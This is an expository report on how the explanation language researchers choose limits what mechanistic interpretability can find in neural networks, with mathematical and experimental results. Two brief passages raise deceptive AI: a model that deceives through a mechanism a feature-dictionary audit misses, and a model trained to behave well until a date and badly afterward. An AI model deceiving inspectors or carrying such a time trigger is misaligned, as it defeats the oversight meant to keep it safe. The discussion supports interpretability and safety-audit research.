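# How the choice of explanation language limits what mechanistic interpretability can discover

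## What an explanation language is and how it can limit a search

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an automatic procedure changes the parameters, often billions of them, until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Developers design that procedure, but they do not write the method the network ends up using, and in almost all cases they do not understand it, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

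To recover the method a network uses, researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test those proposals. They must write the result in some form, such as a program, a diagram, a list of features or a paragraph of English. That form is an explanation language, and the choice of language affects which methods researchers can find.

### Networks, activations and interventions

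Most current work concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe each layer as adding to a running total:

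new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and it does so through several attention heads working in parallel. For each position *i*, a head assigns a weight *A*(*i*, *j*) to every position *j* from which it can read, and the weights add up to one. It then takes the weighted average of the activations at those positions, multiplies it by a fixed matrix *W*, and adds the result to the activation at *i*:

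output(*i*) = *W* · Σⱼ *A*(*i*, *j*) *h*(*j*)

Researchers say that a head "attends to" the positions with large weights.

An intervention is a change to an activation partway through the computation. Researchers may delete a head's output, or replace it with the same head's output on a different text, and see how the prediction changes. Interventions help them find circuits. A circuit is a part of the network's computation that produces a particular behaviour. Its nodes are heads, layers or smaller units, and its edges are the flow of information between them.

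They also help to test faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. Two networks can give identical answers by different methods, so an explanation that predicts a network's answers may still be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues report that researchers often call a circuit faithful if removing it degrades the behaviour and the behaviour survives when all activations outside the circuit are replaced with those from another input. Few circuits fully pass this test, and a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, adds that any mechanistic explanation is relative to a behaviour and to a distribution of examples. For example, an account of how a network closes brackets in computer code may fail on brackets in poetry.

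A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network is said to represent in its activations, such as "this text is in French". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use the word instead for the piece of the network that encodes the property, and that the two meanings raise different questions. Asking whether a model represents French at all is different from asking where and in what shape it does so.

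The most common answer about shape is the linear representation hypothesis: networks encode features as directions, or linear subspaces, of their activations. In its strong version every activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a fixed direction and each α is the strength of that feature on the current input. The weak version holds only that some features work this way. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, since adding a single direction to a model's activations can often change its behaviour in the expected way. They also list enough counterexamples to treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation and not a law.

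### The four parts of an explanation language

An explanation language has four parts. Its primitives are the basic terms, which no other term in the language defines. Its combining rules determine how primitives can be combined, for example by addition, logical gates or function calls. Its alignment map matches each variable in the explanation to the parts or directions of the activations that stand for it. Its measure of simplicity ranks the explanations that fit, usually by description length, which is the number of bits needed to write an explanation in the language.

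School arithmetic shows why all four matter. If the primitives include "digit" and "carry", the rule for adding two numbers takes a few lines. If the only primitives are individual sums such as 6 + 9 = 15, the same rule becomes an endless table. If the alignment map assigns the carry to the wrong part of the network, a correct rule will appear false. Without a preference for simpler explanations, there is no reason to choose the rule over the table.

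### One attention head in five languages

Barez and colleagues describe the role of a previous-token head, which attends to the token before the current one, in a two-layer transformer that continues repeated patterns. Given the sequence A B C A B, the transformer should predict C. The previous-token head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C contains the information that B came before. At the second B, an induction head in the next layer attends to that position and makes C a more likely prediction.

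RASP is a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. One operation selects positions, as an attention head does, and another gathers the values at those positions. In these languages, a head that fetches the previous token can be written in one line, roughly `aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)`. For each position, this line selects the position whose index is one lower and gathers its token.

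Causal abstraction compares the network with a simpler algorithm, drawn as a diagram of variables and arrows, by checking whether matching interventions on both have matching effects. In this example, the diagram needs one variable per position for the previous token, and the alignment map links that variable to the head's output. To test this, a researcher takes a text in which the previous token is "red" and replaces the head's output with its output from a text in which the previous token is "blue". If the account is right, the network should then behave as if the previous token were "blue".

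General-purpose code is a looser option, with far more primitives and no requirement that a transformer could carry out the steps. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python functions that take a sentence and return a head's attention weights. For the previous-token head such a function might be:

```python
def previous_token(tokens):
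    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[0, 0] = 1            # the first token has no predecessor
    for i in range(1, n):
        A[i, i - 1] = 1
    return A
```

The function describes where the head attends but not what it copies, because the alignment map in this set-up connects programs only to attention weights.

Natural language is the most familiar of the five and the vaguest. The sentence "each position attends to the token just before it" doesn't specify what happens at the first token, which the code has to handle. An explanation in English also depends on English having the right words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that networks form concepts for which people have no word. They accept that a long enough description might capture any such concept, but think it would be too cumbersome to reuse.

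Feature dictionaries are based on the linear representation hypothesis. A feature dictionary is a learned list of directions whose weighted sums approximate a network's activations. The sums are sparse, meaning that only a few directions are active at once. Researchers usually obtain a dictionary by training a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The previous-token head is awkward to describe this way because its output is different for every possible previous token, and a dictionary has no entry meaning "whatever the previous token was". It can have one entry for "the previous token was *red*", another for "the previous token was *blue*", and so on, which comes to about 50,000 entries for a 50,000-token vocabulary.

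That figure is an upper limit, and how close a dictionary comes to it depends on the measure of simplicity. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, the output of one attention head can vary in only 64 independent directions. A dictionary could therefore describe the head with 64 entries, nearly all of them active all the time. Sparse training penalises having so many entries active at once and favours many entries used one at a time. Entries for single vocabulary items do occur in practice, and *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that 91% of those in GPT-2 Small are in the first layer. Their importance varied with the type of autoencoder. With one type, deleting an entry could destroy the network's prediction of that token, but with another the network recovered almost at once.

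Something similar happens with induction. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a dictionary of 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer, allowing each feature to write in only one direction. Induction appeared as clusters of features that used nearly the same heads. The researchers recognised that a single behaviour that moves many kinds of information would produce such clusters, but they found no clear cutoff in cluster size between broad behaviours and narrow ones.

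Real heads are seldom as simple as the example. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have several unrelated roles. A single role can also be spread across several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) split up the parameters of a small language model and found this for previous-token behaviour. A language that takes the single head as its primitive would misdescribe both cases.

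### When a difference between languages is a loss

Five accounts of one head can all be true, so a difference in vocabulary does not by itself mean that any account has missed something. Researchers disagree about how much the choice of vocabulary matters. Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", which suggests that some divisions are better than others because of how the network is built. Williams and colleagues doubt that a complex system has one natural division. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding, and they expect different purposes to require different decompositions.

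The question in this report's title applies on either view. Even if no description is uniquely correct, a language limits discovery whenever researchers using it cannot predict or change something that they could with another language. This can happen in four ways.

**The language cannot express the mechanism.** Researchers often look for induction heads with a score that checks whether a head matches repeated tokens. A post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal, shows that heads in later layers perform a fuzzier induction that does not match on tokens directly. The score does not track this behavior because it can only represent matches between identical tokens. Concept bottleneck models are a more extreme case. They force a network's computation through a list of concepts that people chose beforehand, and Barez and colleagues note that this rules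 out discovering any feature that is not on the list.

**The language can express the mechanism only at great length.** In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues explained addition with transcoders, which are relatives of the sparse autoencoder that imitate a layer's computation. The transcoders produced a table with entries for individual sums, such as "6 + 9 ends in 5", although one rule covers all hundred pairs of digits. The researchers call the table accurate in a sense, but it misses structure that other work has found in how transformers represent numbers. They estimate that capturing all of a model's computation this way would take an "astronomical number" of features. Such length limits what a search can find because every search has finite resources. A dictionary of fixed size will hold some fragments of the table but no feature that corresponds to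 addition itself.

**The language can express the mechanism briefly, but the search never reaches it.** Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. A person might solve the task with ordinary carrying, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which in effect treats numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. The core of the method fits in one line of ordinary trigonometry, cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, yet researchers understood the network's strategy only in retrospect.

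Automated searches have the same weakness. Hayes and colleagues gave their program-writing model instructions that suggested patterns to look for, such as "attend to previous token", which makes familiar patterns more likely to come up. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, the best-fitting program in their collection was one the model had written for a different head, so Python could express a better program than the search had found for that head. Some of that gap is expected when picking the best of many candidates, but it still shows how much can depend on the search.

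Familiar words can also lead a search to the wrong answer. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a unit that tracked positive and negative sentiment fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues warn that such a label hides how the network's version probably differs from the human concept.

**The language is so permissive that it fits anything.** Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a large enough dictionary could give every training example its own entry, which would reconstruct the network's behaviour very well but reveal no general pattern. A Python program containing a table of stored answers would do the same, and so would an alignment map flexible enough to find any variable anywhere. In Bushnaq and colleagues' experiments, the number of entries that transcoders used rose roughly in line with the number available, while their own method used between 6,500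 and 7,000 parts across an eightfold range of capacity. They attribute this to a stricter test, which requires that the parts treated as unnecessary can be removed in any combination, not just all together.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Adding "previous token" as a primitive shortens the description of one head to a single term, but adding thousands of primitives enlarges the space to search and makes it easier to fit a network by accident.

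The available evidence does not bear equally on all four. A proof can show that a language cannot express something, expresses it only at length, or fits everything, but it reveals little about which explanations a researcher or program would try. Small networks with a known mechanism are better for studying the search, because the experimenter can check whether it overlooked a correct explanation that was available. Comparing two groups' explanations of the same network in different vocabularies can reveal an omission without establishing its cause. Full-size language models matter most in practice but are the hardest to learn from. Nobody knows their true mechanisms, so a poor explanation may mean that the language was too weak, the budget too small or the search unlucky.

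A safety audit that relies on a feature dictionary could miss deception, because the dictionary is a simplified stand-in for the model. Barez and colleagues argue that if inspectors searched the dictionary for signs of deception and found none, this would show only that the mechanism is missing from the dictionary. The inspectors could then pass a model as safe even though it deceives through a mechanism that has no entry, or through one spread over thousands of entries that each look harmless.

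## Mathematical results on simplicity and choice of language

An explanation that is short in one language may be long in another, so the choice of language could decide which explanation counts as the simplest. A theorem from the 1960s limits how much an explanation's length can differ between general-purpose languages, but the limit is too loose to help much with explanations of neural networks.

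### Description length and the invariance theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For a programming language A,

K_A(*x*) = the smallest length, in bits, of any program in A that prints *x* and then stops

A string of 10,000 1s has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. A string of 10,000 coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to 10,000 bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

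Explanations usually make some mistakes, so statisticians add the cost of correcting them:

L(data) = L(model) + L(data | model)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the rule, and the second is the number needed to recover the data once the rule is known. The best rule has the smallest total. A complete table of answers makes the second term zero but the first very large, while a rule that is too crude makes the first term small but the second large.

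A language is universal if it can simulate any other programming language, given enough memory. Python, Java and LISP all qualify. The invariance theorem holds that for any two universal languages A and B there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

|K_A(*x*) − K_B(*x*)| ≤ *c*

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give a short proof that changing the programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a constant. Suppose a LISP program translates Java into LISP. Putting that translator in front of the shortest Java program for *x* gives a LISP program for *x*, so the LISP complexity exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the translator. A translator in the other direction gives the reverse bound. Neither translator depends on *x*, so the difference becomes negligible for very long strings. Theorists rely on this result. According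 to *Realism about the external world* (2026), they treat the choice of universal machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every choice.

### Why the guarantee is weak for explanations

The constant may be large compared with explanations of network parts, which are short. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's expectation that reasonable languages would differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". The Python function for a previous-token head in the last section has about 150 characters without its comment, or 1,200 bits at eight bits per character. A constant in the tens of thousands would far exceed that, and even a few hundred bits would be a substantial fraction of its length. The constant also applies to each candidate separately, so the difference in length between two candidates can change by up to 2*c*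 bits from one language to another. If one mechanism is simpler than another by less than that in Python, it may be the more complex of the two in another universal language.

There is no upper limit on *c* across all pairs of languages. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. On an ordinary computer, the shortest program that prints a string *s* of a million coin flips is almost certainly about a million bits long. A second computer prints *s* if its input is the single bit 0. If its input begins with 1, it ignores that bit and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. The second computer is universal, since it can run every ordinary program by adding one bit to the front, but it can print *s* from a one-bit program. The invariance theorem still holds, with a constant of about a million. An explanation language could similarly make the explanation of a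 network very short by including a primitive that means "whatever this network does".

*LT^2C^2* (2013), a study of the complexity of short sequences, treats this dependence as a fundamental problem because any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. Grünwald and Vitányi call the whole theory "inherently asymptotic", meaning that it supports statements about how complexity grows as strings get longer, but the complexity of one particular string means little.

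Many explanation languages are also not universal. A feature dictionary can add directions together but has no loops or function calls, and dialects of RASP differ in what they can express. For such languages, the theorem's bound holds in only one direction. Translating a feature dictionary into Python adds at most a fixed length to an explanation, but a feature dictionary can't implement a Python interpreter, so there is no limit on how much longer its explanations can be than the Python ones.

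The theorem also compares the shortest programs without limiting how long it takes to find them. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Grünwald and Vitányi add that programs which approach it from above are excessively slow, and that in general nobody can tell whether the current estimate is good. Even a small constant can make a search much longer, because the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit. A search that tries every program in order of length takes about a million times longer if the target is 20 bits longer, and 20 bits is less than three characters of Python.

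### Parity with and without exclusive-or

The parity function shows how large these differences can be. It takes a row of on/off inputs and returns "yes" if an odd number of them are on.

One simple language allows only an OR of ANDs, which is a list of cases such as "input 1 is on and input 2 is off and …". In a list that describes when an odd number of ten inputs are on, every case has to mention all ten, because flipping an omitted input would change the right answer without changing whether the case applied. Each case therefore covers exactly one of the 1,024 possible input patterns. Half of those patterns have an odd number of inputs on, so the shortest possible list has 512 cases of ten items each.

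Exclusive-or returns "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If it is a primitive, computing the parity of ten inputs takes nine operations. The first combines two inputs, and each later one combines the previous result with the next input.

A language without exclusive-or can still build it from AND, OR and NOT:

*a* XOR *b* = (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*)

This takes four gates, so nine exclusive-ors take 36. But *a* and *b* each appear twice in the formula. If the language has no way to name a result and reuse it, and *a* is itself a long expression, the writer must copy out that expression in full both times. Adding one input at a time in this way produces a formula in which inputs appear 1,534 times. Splitting the inputs into two halves, and each half again, reduces this to 112.

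| Language | Ten inputs | Twenty inputs |
|---|---|---|
| OR of ANDs | 5,120 mentions of inputs | about 10.5 million mentions |
| Nested AND, OR and NOT, without names | 112 mentions | 448 mentions |
| AND, OR and NOT gates with named results | 36 gates | 76 gates |
| Exclusive-or as a primitive | 9 operations | 19 operations |

If a language allows names for intermediate results, the lack of exclusive-or makes the description only four times as long, however many inputs there are. Without names, this factor grows with the number of inputs. At 1,024 inputs, the nested formula mentions inputs more than a million times, while the circuit with named results has 4,092 gates. If the language also allows a loop, two or three lines are enough for any number of inputs.

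The rules for combining primitives can therefore matter as much as the primitives themselves. If the language allows new definitions, a researcher who starts with the wrong primitives can define better ones while adding little to the length of the explanation. DreamCoder, a program-writing system covered later, adds new terms when they shorten the total description. Feature dictionaries have no rule for adding terms this way. The transcoder account of addition in the last section has separate entries for individual sums, much as an OR of ANDs lists each case separately.

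### Grue and the choice of predicates

Parity has a known right answer, and the choice of language changes only the length of that answer. When the evidence is incomplete, vocabulary can also affect which answer looks right. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented colour word in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, based on lectures he gave in 1953.

Suppose every emerald examined before some future time *t* is green. This seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman calls a thing *grue* if it is examined before *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so each observation that supports "all emeralds are green" equally supports "all emeralds are grue". The two claims have the same form, but they conflict about any emerald first examined after *t*, which is green according to the first claim and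 blue according to the second.

Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words are taken as basic, so "grue" can't be dismissed as artificial on the grounds that its definition mentions one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry shows this with a second word, *bleen*, which means "examined before *t* and blue, or not examined before *t* and green". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen". The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so neither is better on grammatical or logical grounds. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) treats this as a problem for Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simpler hypothesis, because the strange hypothesis becomes the simple one when "grue" is a basic term.

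Goodman's answer was that when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should prefer the one whose predicates are better entrenched, meaning that people have used them more in past predictions. People have often made predictions using "green" and have hardly ever used "grue". Goodman (1983), in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, concluded that the roots of valid induction lie "in our use of language". Other philosophers reply that some predicates are natural. They hold that green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not, whatever words people use.

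Interpretability researchers face a version of the same problem when they label a feature. Suppose a direction in a network's activations is strong on every French text in a test set and weak on everything else. The label "it represents French" fits this evidence, but so does "it represents French for texts in the test set and German for all others". Unlike the emerald collector, researchers can run the network on new texts whenever they like. These tests can rule out any particular rival label, but infinitely many others remain.

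Neither reply applies easily to neural networks. Entrenchment reflects what people have found useful to say, and a network may compute with properties that people have never needed to name. Relying on entrenchment could also rule out a correct description. A developer could train a model to behave well until a certain date and badly afterwards, and the correct description of that model would be grue-like. The appeal to natural predicates fits networks better, since which predicates are natural could depend on how the network is built, but it requires an independent way to recognise them.

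Müller tried to find such a test for universal computers, based on the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to imitate. In the earlier example, the odd computer can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, while the ordinary one needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the odd one. Müller studied a random walk in which each computer reads random bits and turns into whichever computer those bits make it imitate. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each computer would measure how natural that computer was.

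Müller proved that a random walk over all universal computers, moving from each computer to one it imitates, never settles into a stable pattern. There are chains of computers in which each is increasingly likely to imitate the next, so the walk can move along a chain and never return. Smaller sets of computers can have a stable pattern, but the result then depends on which set is chosen. Relabelling every output by a fixed rule turns one suitable set into another that is equally suitable. Müller interprets this as renaming the objects that the strings describe, and argues that any attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will leave at least this ambiguity. This is close to Goodman's point about "green" and "grue". Hutter called the search for natural universal machines the field's most important open problem, and probably its hardest.

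### Compositional description length

Even if no language is neutral, researchers can count their vocabulary as part of an explanation's length. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) proposes a way to do this. It treats an explanation as a message to a person about what a network does. The total length is the length of the explanation plus the bits needed to correct its errors. Because researchers have complete access to the network, they can measure those errors directly. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set a maximum error and look for the shortest explanation that stays within it.

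The length of an explanation in human terms is hard to measure, so they replace it with an upper limit, which they call the compositional description length:

compositional description length = wiring + parts + interpretation

The wiring term is the number of bits needed to describe how the parts connect, and the parts term is the number needed to specify what each kind of part computes. Their sum, the representation cost, depends only on how the researcher has divided up the network. The interpretation term is the amount of description needed to express what the parts compute in human concepts, and it varies from person to person.

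In the parity example, the parts term includes exclusive-or only once, even though the wiring uses it nine times. Someone who had never met exclusive-or would find it harder to interpret, but that difficulty would also add to the total only once. Replacing the 512 cases with nine exclusive-ors would therefore lower the total for almost any reader.

That replacement is an example of what Gauderis and colleagues call compressive refinement, which means rewriting the network's description in terms of new parts without changing what it computes or raising the representation cost. This doesn't guarantee a better explanation, because the new parts may be harder to understand. The total cost falls only if the saving in representation is at least as large as any increase in interpretation cost. Gauderis and colleagues give the example of replacing parts that align linearly with human concepts with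 non-linear parts, which may shorten the description but make it harder to read.

Gauderis and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee under an extra assumption. If the code always gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret, then every compressive refinement improves the explanation. Researchers choose that code based on what they expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical structure. Their choice amounts to a prior, because every code corresponds to a probability distribution in which a description with probability *P* gets a code of −log₂ *P* bits. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that this prior is subjective. They connect it to explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to explain its world.

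Their formal results do not require the conjecture to be true. They argue that if a network has no simpler interpretation, the failure to find a successful refinement will show it. In practice, though, a failed search could equally mean that the researchers chose a poor code or stopped too early. The framework measures the effect of vocabulary in bits, but the number still depends partly on the researchers' expectations.

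A refinement may also be unfaithful to the network. Strict refinement breaks each existing part of the network into smaller ones. In practice, Gauderis and colleagues allow a looser form that requires only that the overall outputs stay close. Nine exclusive-ors would then be an acceptable refinement of a network that had in fact memorised all 512 cases.

### Natural latents and translation between vocabularies

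Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that vocabularies cannot diverge under certain conditions, whereas every result so far has given a reason to expect them to. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who explain the same observations using different latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity in a model that is not directly observed but helps explain what is. Temperature, for example, explains why measurements in different parts of a room agree.

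Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations, and let Λ be a latent variable. The theorem uses three conditions:

- **Agreement.** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Each observer's latent variable accounts for everything the two observations have in common, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to work out Alice's variable, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

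A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Given agreement and mediation, Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob chose, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other, so the observers can translate in both directions.

The proof starts from mediation, which requires everything that X₁ and X₂ share to pass through Bob's variable. Alice's variable is part of what they share, because it can be determined from either one alone. Bob's variable must therefore determine Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable can be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone only if it satisfies redundancy.

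In a container of gas at equilibrium, any sizeable region is enough to determine the temperature almost exactly. Given the temperature, the detailed motion of molecules in one region provides almost no further information about a distant one. Temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent, and any explanation of what distant regions have in common must include a variable that determines the temperature.

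The theorem still gives a useful guarantee when its conditions hold only approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records whether heads or tails came up more often in each batch. Seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about that majority.

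Wentworth and Lorell think shared concepts are normal. They point out that babies learn words from a few examples, that networks appear to contain concepts people recognise, and that researchers can often merge separately trained networks. They also expect systems with limited capacity to settle on natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates. This last point is an intuition, not a theorem, and the examples of convergence do not test whether the variables satisfy the conditions.

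The conditions are hard for a language model and a human reader to meet. The two seldom assign the same probabilities to a text, although the theorem requires them to agree only about the two chosen observations. Mediation is even harder to satisfy. For example, the candidate latent could be "this book is in French", with the first and second halves of the book as the observations. Either half reveals the language, so redundancy holds. But the halves also share characters, a subject and a style, so they are not independent even when the language is known. Mediation therefore fails, and the language is not a natural latent for these observations.

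Part of the result still applies. Any variable that satisfies mediation must determine everything that both halves reveal. If a model's activations captured everything in the first half that bears on the second, they would have to determine the language. They might do so in a very complicated way, because the theorem guarantees that a function from one variable to the other exists but doesn't limit the function's length. The raw text of the first half would satisfy the guarantee as well as a simple direction for French would.

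Natural latents also describe what different parts of the world have in common, which may not include the steps of a calculation. Suppose the ten inputs to the parity function are independent coin flips, split into two observations of five. The overall parity fails redundancy because neither group of five gives any information about it. It also fails mediation because, once the overall parity is known, the parity of one group determines the parity of the other. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect two observers to share the concept of parity, even though they would need that concept to explain a network that computes it.

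Proofs like these can establish that a translation exists, or that one language needs 512 cases where another needs nine operations, but not which mechanism a particular network learned in training. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that networks of moderate size can approximate any efficiently computable function by combining small pieces, but this shows only that a compact mechanism is possible. To tell whether a network chains exclusive-ors or has stored every odd pattern, researchers have to intervene on its activations. They also have to limit how freely they match activations to variables, because without a limit they can match any algorithm to any network.

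## Proofs and experiments on matching algorithms to networks

If researchers place no limits on the alignment map, they can match a network to any algorithm that gives the same answers. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved this under fairly mild assumptions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They also found near-perfect matches for untrained networks with random parameters. Most studies avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, but later work has shown that even with a linear map, researchers can find a mechanism that the network does not use.

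### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

To compare an algorithm with a network, researchers first write the algorithm as a diagram of variables in which earlier variables determine later ones. Take a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four items, and the answer is "yes" if the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. One algorithm for this task has two inner variables, L and R:

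L = (*x*₁ equals *x*₂)

R = (*x*₃ equals *x*₄)

answer = (L equals R)

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but gives one variable the value it has on a second input, the source. Suppose the base is red, red, blue, green. L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no". If the first two items of the source differ, L is false there. Using that value in the run on the base makes L and R both false, and the answer changes to "yes".

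To do the same thing in a network, researchers need to know which part of an activation stands for L. The alignment map φ supplies this information. It rewrites an activation *h* as a new list of numbers φ(*h*) of the same length, and it assigns separate blocks of that list to separate variables. Some numbers may belong to no variable. The map must be reversible, so that researchers can change the list and then turn it back into an activation. The intervention has four steps:

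1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and record the activations *h*_b and *h*_s at the chosen layer.
2. Compute φ(*h*_b) and φ(*h*_s).
3. Replace L's block in φ(*h*_b) with L's block from φ(*h*_s).
4. Apply φ⁻¹ to the result, and let the network continue from there.

If the network's answer also changes from "no" to "yes", the algorithm has passed one test. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Guessing would score about 50% on a balanced yes/no task. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if some φ makes the answers agree for every base, every source and every choice of variables to swap. Stricter definitions also cover interventions that set a variable to a value no input produces, but studies of neural networks usually swap only values from real inputs.

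### Distributed alignment search

The usual method for finding φ is distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced. Researchers choose an algorithm, a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, and start with a random φ. They then draw a base and a source, work out the algorithm's answer after the swap, and perform the same swap in the network. Gradient descent adjusts φ to raise the probability that the network gives that answer, while the network's own parameters stay fixed. After many thousands of swaps, researchers measure IIA on pairs they kept out of the search.

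This procedure scores φ only on whether it produces the right final answers. It does not separately check that L's block contains L in a form that the rest of the network uses. The result therefore depends heavily on which maps the search may consider. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map.

| Alignment map | What the intervention swaps | Assumption about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Individual neurons | Each variable has neurons of its own |
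| Linear | Coordinates of a rotated activation | Each variable has a direction or linear subspace of its own |
| Non-linear | Coordinates computed by a small reversible network | Variables may take any reversible form, including curved ones |

Choosing linear maps therefore assumes the linear representation hypothesis before the test begins. Sutter and colleagues point out that networks compute non-linear functions, so there is no reason in advance to expect them to store everything linearly. They cite evidence that language models place the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear map can still isolate a circle if its block has two coordinates and no other variable is stored in that plane. But it cannot separate two variables that a network has mixed non-linearly, so a correct algorithm would get a low score in that case.

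### Many explanations of one small network

Even a search over individual neurons can produce conflicting explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or perfectly from two slightly noisy bits.

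They first looked for circuits that could do the task without the rest of the network, and found 85 that each computed exclusive-or without error. A circuit could also have several valid interpretations, in which its neurons stood for different logic gates.

They then started from the algorithm instead and looked for it in the network. They tested only two candidates:

(*A* OR *B*) AND NOT (*A* AND *B*)

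(*A* AND NOT *B*) OR (*B* AND NOT *A*)

Both formulas compute exclusive-or, but their inner variables differ. After the first step of the upper formula, the inputs 01 and 10 look the same, because both make (*A* OR *B*) true and (*A* AND *B*) false. After the first step of the lower formula, 01 and 10 look different, but 00 and 11 look the same. Méloux and colleagues nevertheless found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. This is possible because each mapping tests only the neurons that it assigns to variables. A network can keep all the information about its input in some neurons while others merge 01 with 10 or 00 with 11.

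Two explanations of the same system can often coexist because they answer different questions or simplify the system in different ways. Méloux and colleagues ruled out both reasons by fixing the behaviour to explain and the method of simplification. Their explanations still differed on which steps the network computes or where in the network it computes them. The counts come from a very small network and may not be typical of larger ones, but they show that a perfect score does not guarantee a unique explanation.

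The result also depended on which algorithms Méloux and colleagues tested. If they had tried only the upper formula, they would have seen a perfect IIA and no sign of a competing algorithm. They note that there is no systematic method for choosing candidate algorithms, and that earlier work relied on a few proposed by hand. Vocabulary therefore affects which candidates researchers test, because people tend to propose algorithms that are easy to write in the terms they already have.

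### Why an unrestricted map fits every algorithm

Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms in one network by listing the possibilities. Sutter and colleagues proved that with an unrestricted φ there is a perfect match for every algorithm that solves the task, as long as five assumptions hold:

1. The inputs are countable, which means that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
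2. Different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random parameters almost certainly satisfies the second assumption if its numbers have unlimited precision. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through their small trained network and found that no two produced the same activation. The third assumption can fail in theory, because some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens, but earlier work suggests that this is rare.

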